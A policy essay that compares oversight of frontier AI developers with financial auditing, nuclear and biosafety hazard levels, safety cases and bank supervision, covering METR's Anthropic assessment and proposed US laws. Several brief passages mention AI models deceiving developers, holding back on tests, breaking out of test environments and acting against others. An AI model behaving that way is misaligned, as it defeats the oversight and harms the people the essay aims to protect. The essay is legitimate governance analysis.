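The public has to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it said these details could help other developers. That reason is plausible, and it poses a problem for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, because publishing the evidence could speed it up. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage. METR kept the right to disclose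 that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

Financial auditors do not publish their working papers either. Investors accept this partly because they know which rules the auditor applied, and partly because the oversight board's inspectors can demand the papers and criticise the work. METR's assessment had no equivalent reviewer. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing redacted reports while giving the full text to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. For an assessment like this one, that would probably do more good than arguing over each redaction, provided that the regulator employed people who could understand the evidence.

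METR avoids the conflict of interest that spoiled the Gujarat audits, because donors fund it and it takes no payment from the companies it assesses. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it does accept access to models and tokens, the units in which companies meter model use. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and criticised, among other things, a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

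But METR depends on developers for access, and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access to companies in future. There are also few qualified people. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A central pool of money would not solve these problems. A legal right of entry would solve the access problem, and the shortage of qualified people should ease as more people learn the work.

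On 15 October, while the assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Its criteria for independence are that evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it earns money when Anthropic's products sell, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. American law passed after Enron bars financial auditors from having many ties of this kind with listed clients.

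### Starting without standards

Supporters of AI audits can reply to Cotra that financial auditing also began before anyone had settled the rules. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies to appoint auditors and present a "full and fair" balance sheet, but did not specify what the balance sheet should contain. The auditors were often shareholders with no accounting training. Parliament made audits optional for most companies in 1856 and compulsory again only in 1900.

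Auditors adopted much of their current practice after learning what they had missed. In 1938 investigators discovered that the American drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million in assets. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse had audited the company for years. It had checked the paperwork for drugs supposedly stored in Canadian warehouses but, as was normal at the time, had not gone to look at them. In 1939 the American accountants' institute told its members to observe the counting of stock and to confirm debts with the people who supposedly owed them, and auditors have done both ever since.

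The comparison is encouraging because investors asked for audits before standards were complete, and that is how the missing checks were discovered. It also suggests that assessments such as METR's would improve if examiners could run the unreleased model. An examiner who works from a company's records without running the model is in much the same position as Price Waterhouse was before 1939.

The early auditors had some advantages, however. Merchants had kept double-entry books for centuries, so an auditor in 1844 would find debts and payments recorded in much the same way at a railway as at a brewery. AI developers have no shared form of record, and one company's scores may not be comparable with another's. Financial mistakes were also fairly easy to discover eventually, because a company that has invented its assets will at some point be unable to pay its bills. If an auditor wrongly concludes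 that a model would never work against its developer, nothing may reveal the mistake before the model does serious harm. The profession also took nearly a century to get from the 1844 Act to the rule about counting stock, whereas METR estimates that Anthropic's models made about as much progress in the past year as they previously would have made in two.

These differences favour auditing some claims more fully than others at first. A company's auditor could begin with questions that already have clear answers, such as who can copy the weights, whether tests came before internal use, and whether the public and private versions of a risk report agree. On the model's behaviour, she could publish her methods and as much of her evidence as the company allows, without giving the clean opinion that investors expect on a set of accounts.

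## Nuclear and biological safety rules: hazard levels and safety cases

An auditor can conclude little about a model's behaviour without a written standard for how safe is safe enough. Nuclear and biological safety rules provide part of such a standard through hazard levels, which sort facilities or pathogens by the harm they could do and set safeguards for each level. Nuclear regulators also use safety cases, in which the operator chooses the safeguards and must argue, with evidence, that they are sufficient. AI developers have borrowed both methods.

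### Microbes and plutonium

The American biosafety levels come from a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health first published in 1984. At level 1, students can grow harmless bacteria on an open bench, with lab coats and a handwashing sink. Level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, which kill many of the people they infect. Researchers there may wear sealed suits with their own air supply and take a chemical shower on the way out.

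The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. A technician can test a blood sample for HIV at level 2, but a company that grows the virus in large volumes needs level 3 precautions.

The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, sorts its nuclear buildings mainly by the radioactive material inside. An accident in a category 3 building could seriously harm only people close by. An accident in a category 2 building could harm people elsewhere on the site, and one in a category 1 building, such as a large reactor, could harm people off the site. A building with less than 38.6 grams of plutonium-239 falls below category 3. The threshold was 8.4 grams until officials updated their estimates of the dose that people would receive in an accident. They could change it because they calculate it from how much plutonium a fire would put into the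 air, how much of it someone nearby would breathe in, and what that would do to the body.

### Anthropic's AI safety levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on biosafety levels. Level 1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave people little they couldn't find with a search engine. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that could act by themselves to a limited degree. Anthropic left level 4 and above undefined. The biosafety manual could define its highest levels more fully because researchers had already been handling Marburg and Ebola for years.

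In October 2024 Anthropic separated its descriptions of models and safeguards, using capability thresholds to define what a model could do and the levels to define the protection it then needed. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The change brought the scheme closer to the one in biology, which assigns risk groups to microbes and biosafety levels to laboratories.

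Anthropic first applied level 3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. This precaution matches standard practice in biosafety, where a biologist starts with strict containment for an unfamiliar virus. The biologist can relax or confirm the rules as she learns more about the virus, but an AI developer may replace a model before anyone has determined whether it crossed the threshold.

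| | What determines the level | How an examiner checks it | What the safeguards do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear hazard category | Type and amount of radioactive material | Measures the material and checks the records | Keep the material inside the building |
| Biosafety level | The microbe and the work | Identifies the microbe and watches the work | Keep the microbe inside the laboratory |
| AI Safety Level | What the model can do or help someone do | Runs evaluations and interprets them | Protect the weights from theft and stop customers from misusing the model |

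The last column shows where the comparison is weakest. Nobody outside a level 4 laboratory needs to touch the virus, so the laboratory's designers can keep everyone else out. An AI developer sells access to the model, sometimes to millions of people, and has to block the few dangerous requests without blocking legitimate ones from biologists and security engineers. The comparison works better for preventing theft of the model's weights, because a developer can limit who has access to them much as a laboratory limits who can open the freezer.

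Other developers have adopted similar schemes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Biosafety level 3 laboratories across the United States follow the same manual, but each AI company set its own thresholds, so a customer or an official cannot assume that one company's third level matches another's.

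### A common scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy document, would replace the companies' scales with a public one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. They would model the scale on the Energy Department's nuclear categories and the CDC's biosafety levels. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not manipulation, which OpenAI's tiers include. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

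The document also has a separate plan for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. Such systems would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before use, as new weapons do. Contractors would have to report known risks and serious incidents to the government. A company that knowingly concealed a serious risk could face civil liability for the resulting harm.

A single scale would give courts and examiners a standard to compare a company's conduct with, and it would stop developers from moving their own thresholds when a new model came close to them. But the framework doesn't specify what the scale would measure. The nuclear categories start from grams of material, which predict harm much better than training compute or evaluation scores do.

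Testing the levels against past incidents is a good idea, particularly for cyberattacks. The agencies could use the break-in at Hugging Face to check whether their draft would have put OpenAI's models in a level that required better isolation. They would have much less to learn from on biological weapons, because developers have no comparable record of disasters with AI.

The framework also overstates how strict the older regimes are when it says that America does not let companies decide for themselves how to handle deadly pathogens. The biosafety manual is advisory. Federal officials inspect laboratories that hold certain listed agents, and government grants come with safety conditions, but private laboratories that take no federal money and hold no listed agents have long had considerable freedom. Copying the biosafety levels without adding legal duties would therefore leave AI companies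 with much the same discretion they have now.

### Why a reactor can have a number

Hazard levels rank things by how dangerous they are, but don't measure how likely an accident is. Nuclear engineers try to estimate this likelihood too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. This is a goal rather than a legal limit, but engineers can compare designs with it.

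Engineers estimate the frequency of an accident partly with a fault tree. They put the accident at the top and work down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a simplified, hypothetical reactor, the normal cooling fails once in 20 years, and two backup pumps each fail to start once in 200 attempts. The core overheats only if the normal cooling and both pumps fail. If the pumps fail independently, that happens once in 20 × 200 × 200 = 800,000 years.

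Now suppose that both pumps run on diesel from the same tank, and that the fuel is contaminated once in every 1,000 times it is needed. Contaminated fuel stops both pumps at once, so the core overheats about once in 20,000 years. That is forty times as often as in the earlier estimate, although neither pump has changed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they spend much of their time looking for such links.

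The calculation relies on physics and on records. A reactor that has just shut down still produces about 6 or 7 percent of its full heat, so engineers can calculate how long the fuel will last without water. Records of many thousands of attempts to start similar pumps and valves give reasonable estimates of how often they fail. These failures also aren't deliberately timed to cause the most harm.

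Even so, the numbers have been controversial. Critics faulted the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full analysis of this kind, for understating its uncertainty, and the commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small coolant leak and operator errors. The study had treated both kinds of failure as important, so its method had found a real weakness even though its totals were unreliable.

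Experience also provides a rough check. Five large power reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in somewhat more than 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American benchmark, though four of the five were outside the United States, where designs or rules differed.

Fukushima also shows how a known danger can be left out of the calculation. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences. The company did not raise the defences in time, and the 2011 tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators at once. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, which found that Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge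 while operators followed the formal procedures. An AI company could likewise follow its formal procedures while overlooking an alarming internal result.

### What a number for a model would need

Suppose a regulator decided that a model may add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a large biological attack. The developer would have to know how many people will seriously try to use the model for this, how often they get past its safeguards, and how much its help raises their chance of success. If two people try each year, 1 in 50 gets past the safeguards, and the help then adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of success, the added risk is about 1 in 25,000 a year, which is within the limit.

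But these inputs are guesses. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from 1 in 25 to 1 in 25 million. The ends of this range are unlikely, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction, but a regulator could not use the result to decide whether the model met the limit.

Better data would narrow the range. Controlled trials could measure how much a model helps beginners with harmless laboratory work. Attacks by hired testers could show how often the safeguards fail, though real attackers choose the method that works best and share it. Two filters that each miss 1 dangerous request in 50 would together miss only 1 in 2,500 if they failed independently. They don't fail independently if one trick beats both, and once someone posts that trick online it can work for everybody. The number of people who will try is even harder to estimate,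 because intelligence agencies can count only the plots they discover, and a more capable model may attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

There is even less data on loss of control. An engineer who puts "pump fails to start" at the bottom of a fault tree can look up the failure rate, but no comparable figure is available for how often a given kind of model deceives its developer outside a test. The o3 experiments suggest that this rate depends on what the model expects its grader to reward.

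Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Companies would decide how much risk is acceptable and use that to help set capability thresholds, but would rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. This seems sensible, because a bad risk estimate does less damage when it is only one reason for choosing a threshold than when it directly determines what a company does with a model. Companies would still have to state how much risk the public should bear, which they have usually avoided doing.

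In older industries, a public body usually makes that decision. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In all four, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable by weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers. The company then tests for conditions that the rules define in advance, rates the risk and often must take a specific action. Government and third-party inspectors check at the start and again later.

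Özcan finds that AI companies, under voluntary commitments, instead watch for a loosely defined condition that may lead to a loosely defined response. This is less true in Europe now that the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but those rules still don't state an acceptable probability of harm. The comparison also suggests that regulators don't need a single number like the one used in nuclear safety. A food inspector who finds salmonella in a batch of ready-to-eat chicken can keep it off the shelves without estimating how many people it would make ill. AI regulators could write similar rules, such as requiring a developer to stop a test as soon as an agent contacts a system outside the test.

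### A small safety case

Where regulators can't write such rules, they can ask the company to argue that its own operation is safe. British nuclear operators were already doing this when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore platforms too, and 1992 regulations made them compulsory. Each platform's operator had to identify the major hazards and show how it controlled them, because a platform's dangers depend on its layout, its wells and its crew. The same reasoning appeals to people who work on AI, where a detailed rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect.

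A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. In a hypothetical example, the developer of a fairly small model claims that offering it through the company's own servers will not enable a beginner to shut down a hospital's computers. The argument has four steps:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A beginner would need help to enter the network, spread through it and lock its files | Reports on 40 past attacks on hospitals |
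| The model could not do all this in a practice network | Records of 600 failed attempts |
| The practice network was no harder to attack than a real hospital's | A review by two hospital security managers |
| No beginner will get more out of the model than the testers did | Two weeks of work by six specialists |

The fourth step has the weakest support. The 600 failures make it likely that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.5 percent of attempts under the testers' conditions, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform with a better prompt or a new tool. The model might also have recognised the test and held back. More runs of the same test would not help with either problem.

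Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each of the first three steps and 60 percent confident in the fourth. If her doubts about the steps are independent, she should be only about 51 percent confident in the whole argument. Being certain of the second step would raise this only to about 54 percent. A safety case makes it fairly easy to see that the developer should spend its money on the fourth step, which could be hard to see in a long report full of test results.

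Developers of the most capable models can no longer rely on an argument of this kind, because those models are good at cyberattacks. They have to argue instead that filters, monitoring and account checks will stop misuse, or that the model would not attempt serious harm of its own accord. They can gather evidence about filters by paying people to try to break them. There is no settled method for testing a model's own inclinations, so a safety case based on them would have a weak step close to its main conclusion.

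### The Nimrod and its safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. Because the Nimrod had flown for more than thirty years, most of the people involved had assumed it was safe and treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over the work, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, have the people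 who operate the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the criticism further in 2011, arguing that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She said engineers should instead search for ways the system could cause harm. She also found little published evidence that safety cases prevent accidents better than other kinds of regulation.

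Her objection applies especially to AI. A developer usually wants to release its model soon, and the team that writes the case may have spent months building the model. Arguing that a new model is safe because it is much like the last one, which caused no disaster, also repeats the Nimrod assumption, but with months of experience rather than three decades.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues answered this in *Safety Cases* (2024), a proposal for adapting the method to advanced AI. They recommended that a separate team write a case that the model is too risky, and that the regulator read both cases. They called the second one a risk case, a term Haddon-Cave had used to mean only a better safety case. The proposal addresses Leveson's point about bias if the second team has equal access to the model and doesn't depend on the developer's approval, but it can't supply evidence that neither team knows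 how to collect.

Other supporters answer that the method has to continue after release. Kierans and colleagues cite a finding by Rismani and colleagues that hazard-analysis tools from aviation and medical devices reveal dangers in machine learning but need continuous monitoring to remain workable. A safety case for a model could list the findings that would invalidate it, such as a published way to bypass the model's filters, and require the developer to restrict access until it has repaired the argument. The Nimrod's safety case left hazards open and had no such requirement.

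Kierans and colleagues also think better catalogues of AI risks make it easier to transfer safety cases from nuclear power. A catalogue should help a developer notice hazards it would otherwise miss, and missed hazards were part of the problem with the Nimrod. It would not help with the fourth step in the hospital example, where the developer knows the hazard but cannot show that its testers found the model's limit.

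### What researchers use the nuclear analogy for

Hazard categories and safety cases are only a small part of what people have taken from nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use that history to draw lessons for AI governance. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. The works had to focus mainly on AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear field. Hatz excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons.

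The works fall into four groups. The first is about the years around the first atomic bomb, when scientists could see the danger coming. Toby Ord, for instance, points out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. The second group covers rivalry between states, and the third covers international bodies and treaties. The fourth and most recent is about safety rules within one country, and Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic.

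The history of nuclear control often serves as a warning for AI oversight. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and a plan that locks in one country's lead in AI may fail for the same reason. Many researchers have considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but most stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium and changes faster than an institution can respond.

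Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies would probably fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weaker one to copy nuclear rules, since copying them requires the two technologies to be more alike. The review also can't show how often the analogy is useful, because authors who found nothing to learn from it were unlikely to write a work that met the review's criteria.

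The domestic group bears most directly on hazard levels and safety cases. These proposals would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, and would have regulators with technical expertise monitor development as well as release. Some also draw on nuclear liability law. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the US nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and Kierans and colleagues suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI companies to accept federal certification. They acknowledge that a cap on compensation does not limit the harm itself, so certification would need to involve more than completing forms.

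Several researchers treat advanced computer chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make, as AI's equivalent of uranium. Sastry and colleagues favour controlling chips but note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. While a country with a bomb design still needs uranium, someone who downloads the weights has the finished model and needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it.

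## Bank supervision: resident examiners and rules for companies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors permanently at every nuclear power plant, because a plant that was safe when it opened can become dangerous through neglect or bad decisions. Officials supervise the largest American banks in much the same way. A government supervisor who works continuously inside a regulated company is called a resident examiner. Some members of Congress now want similar supervisors at AI companies.

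### How examiners supervise a bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States, and the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own them. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest holding companies. Large banks send in some reports daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. Examiners spend most of their time reading these reports, but they can also demand almost any document, question staff and attend internal meetings.

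Suppose a bank's loans on office buildings grow from 8 to 20 percent of its lending in a year. All the borrowers are paying, and no rule limits the share. A licensing official approved the bank decades ago and has no reason to look again. An auditor checks that the loans exist and that the accounts value them properly. An examiner can ask the head of lending why he is comfortable with the change, and may find that nobody has worked out what would happen if rents fell by 30 percent. She can then tell the bank to do the calculation by June and press it to lend more cautiously in the meantime.

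She can do this before the bank has broken any specific rule, because American law lets supervisors act against "unsafe or unsound" practices, a phrase Congress left undefined. Supervisors usually begin with a private letter listing what the bank must fix. If that fails, they can move on to a private agreement, a public order, fines or the removal of executives. They also give the bank a confidential rating, and a poor one can stop it from buying other banks.

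The bank is not allowed to publish the letters or the rating. This secrecy makes managers more willing to talk, and it prevents a minor criticism from frightening depositors. It also prevents the public from knowing whether the examiners are doing their job.

Examiners mostly judge how well a bank manages its risks and leave the business decisions to the bank. In its Pre-Cert pilot, the FDA tried to judge software companies similarly, but it lacked the powers that make banks take their examiners seriously.

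### Examiners at an AI company

The legal scholar Peter Wills proposed this form of oversight for AI in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). He describes supervision as combining wide access to information with discretion over what to do with it. The two depend on each other, because an official who may ask for anything has to choose what to ask for, and a company has little reason to answer fully if the official can't act on the answers. Wills would let supervisors prohibit, delay or undo the deployment of a frontier model, or order changes to the model.

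At an AI company, an examiner might learn that engineers want to let a new model run experiments overnight without supervision. She could read the model's logs and written reasoning from last week and ask the safety team which results they couldn't explain. If one evaluation looked surprisingly good, her colleagues could repeat it. To see what the model can do, they might also need a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests. They would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

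Resident examiners would address several weaknesses of other templates. It is harder for a company to prepare for an examiner who may ask about anything than for a fixed test. Examiners who stay for years can also learn how a complicated company works. Above all, they would be there during internal deployment, which a review at release comes too late to cover.

Continuous supervision is expensive, so governments reserve it for industries where an accident could do great harm and there are few companies to watch. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and between three and six frontier AI companies. Twenty examiners at each of six companies would make 120 people. If each cost $400,000 a year including overheads, the total would be $48 million, or $8 million per company. Bank supervisors usually recover their costs through fees on banks. If AI supervisors did the same, $8 million would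 be less than 1 percent of a billion-dollar research budget.

AI examiners could do much of their work remotely, so they would not all need desks at the company. The same is true of bank supervisors, because most of a bank's business is on computers, whereas nuclear inspectors have to look at pumps and valves. The OCC stations staff in banks' offices, but British supervisors generally do not. The main exception for AI is work on the model's weights. Examiners should probably do that on the company's premises, since a second copy in a government office would give thieves another target. Wills recognises this security risk and also warns of mission creep, in which legislators ask the supervisor to handle privacy, discrimination and other matters that need different expertise.

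### Rules that follow the company

A supervisor needs to know which companies to supervise. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend entity-based regulation, meaning rules that apply to the company developing AI rather than to a particular model or use. They think models and uses are both poor bases for deciding who the rules should cover.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That month OpenAI introduced o1, a model that improved its answers by doing more computation after the user asked a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although the computation used to train it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

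Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones, and it is unclear whether that computation should count. The same question arises when a training run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier point. A developer might also use a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then use that design to train a successor with too little computation to be covered.

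Legislators could list dangerous abilities in the rules, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Rules about models also miss some dangers, such as a spy stealing a training method or a company quietly abolishing its safety committee. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance when a capable agent that lacks specialised knowledge of biology is combined with a weaker model that has it.

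Uses are a poor trigger for regulation for other reasons too. A customer may be the victim of a model's deception and can hardly detect it. Rules for uses also reach far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, which required written assessments of AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. This is a good argument against that bill, but a narrower bill could cover only the software that ranks the applicants.

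Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a tablet already in a pharmacy doesn't usually become more dangerous because its maker starts behaving badly, whereas a failure inside a bank can make a safe account risky overnight. A model that runs on its developer's servers is more like the account, because the developer can change it and must keep its safeguards working. A model that customers have downloaded is closer to the tablet.

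Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion (an illustrative figure) on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year. Legislators can follow companies' budgets more easily than training methods, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. The law would also not need to define what counts as a new model, because a covered company could report at regular intervals on important new abilities in anything it was training, storing or offering to customers, and whenever it made a major decision likely to increase those abilities substantially.

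A developer that spent $1.5 billion might try to avoid the rules by putting $500 million into each of three subsidiaries and claiming that none had reached the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. There are also so few frontier developers that officials would probably notice such a split.

They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to companies that spend much less. They admit they have no very good answer beyond heavy investment in protecting infrastructure, but argue that companies at the frontier will still pose distinctive risks. A spending threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find the companies likely to create a new danger first, although it will not find everyone who can copy them a few years later.

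The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined its spending test with thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Rep. Trahan's office, and let an official raise all of them by regulation. Raising them would keep small companies exempt as the industry grew, but the official would need to lower them if dangerous models became cheaper to build.

Entity-based regulation does not have to involve examiners. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from publishing information about risky activities to constant inspection like that at nuclear plants, but do not choose among them.

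### The SAFE AI Act

The American proposal closest to resident examination is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline on 19 November 2026. Beyer's news release of 2 December, carried by Targeted News Service, announced a discussion draft, which invites comments before the bill is formally introduced.

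The outline that the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) combines safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency with government oversight. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger protections. Jacobs complained that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy described the bill more modestly, as a way to have outsiders check the companies' work.

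Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The rival MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. Under the draft, models would also have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

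Testing before internal deployment would fill a gap in most existing rules. In its September letter to the Senate, ARI complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. It argued that voluntary transparency extends only as far as the companies allow. Unlike METR at Anthropic, an evaluator with a legal right of access would not need an invitation.

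An AI evaluator who spent most of her time testing models would have a different job from a bank examiner, who rarely tests products herself and learns more from asking how managers make decisions. The AI evaluator should probably test models and question managers, because a model can pass its tests even at a company that ignores warnings.

The government would also need enough evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different framework, under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing and tools. The SAFE AI Act would add the power to block, but an understaffed agency might be reluctant to block a model it had not finished testing. The paper also suggests that,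 with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This supports the SAFE AI Act's choice to have officials do the testing.

Most of the draft would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost immediately. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, models would advance as much in those 18 months as they previously did in about three years. The agency needs time to hire people and write standards, but evaluators could enter the companies before the standards apply, with a right to observe and ask questions, and learn how each one works.

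### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can have access, expertise and legal powers and still fail to prevent a disaster. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

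The Federal Reserve's own review, which its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, published that April, shows that examiners had found much of what was wrong:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about the bank's preparations for a shortage of cash |
| May 2022 | Found serious weaknesses in the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit |
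| August 2022 | Lowered the bank's rating and began work on a private agreement to make it improve |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding about its unreliable forecasts of the effects of interest rates |
| March 2023 | Had not completed the agreement when the bank failed |

By then the bank had 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had also noticed problems with its handling of interest rates in 2020 and 2021 but had not issued formal findings about them. They were planning to lower that part of its rating when the bank failed.

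The review blames the bank's managers first, but also explains why supervisors were slow to act. They did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. A smaller team supervised it until 2021, when it passed $100 billion in assets and moved into the programme for large banks. The stricter rules were phased in so gradually that it would not have faced its first official stress test until 2024. Examiners also tended to collect more evidence and seek consensus before acting, and they spent more than seven months on a supervisory agreement that they never delivered.

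Policy made this caution worse. Congress loosened the rules for banks of this size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve then reduced its own requirements. Staff told the review they had felt pressure to lighten the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion. Barr thought tougher supervision would probably have made the bank more resilient, though he did not claim it would certainly have prevented its failure.

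Silicon Valley Bank's failure shows that discretion lets an examiner wait as well as act early. One failure can't show how well supervision works overall, because the public seldom hears about banks that quietly fixed their problems. The bank's most important weakness was that it outgrew its safeguards, and AI developers can do the same within a year or two. An AI law could therefore set automatic consequences for problems that go unfixed too long. For example, a company that had not fixed a serious weakness in its monitoring after 60 days could lose permission to give its internal agents new powers until it did. The examiner could request an exception, but would have to justify it in writing to her superiors.

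### Examiners who grow too close

Examiners may also hold back because of capture. This can be material, as when an examiner goes easy on a bank that might later hire her, or cultural, as when she spends years among well-paid, confident people and starts to share their assumptions. Supervision is especially exposed to both because so much of it depends on private judgement.

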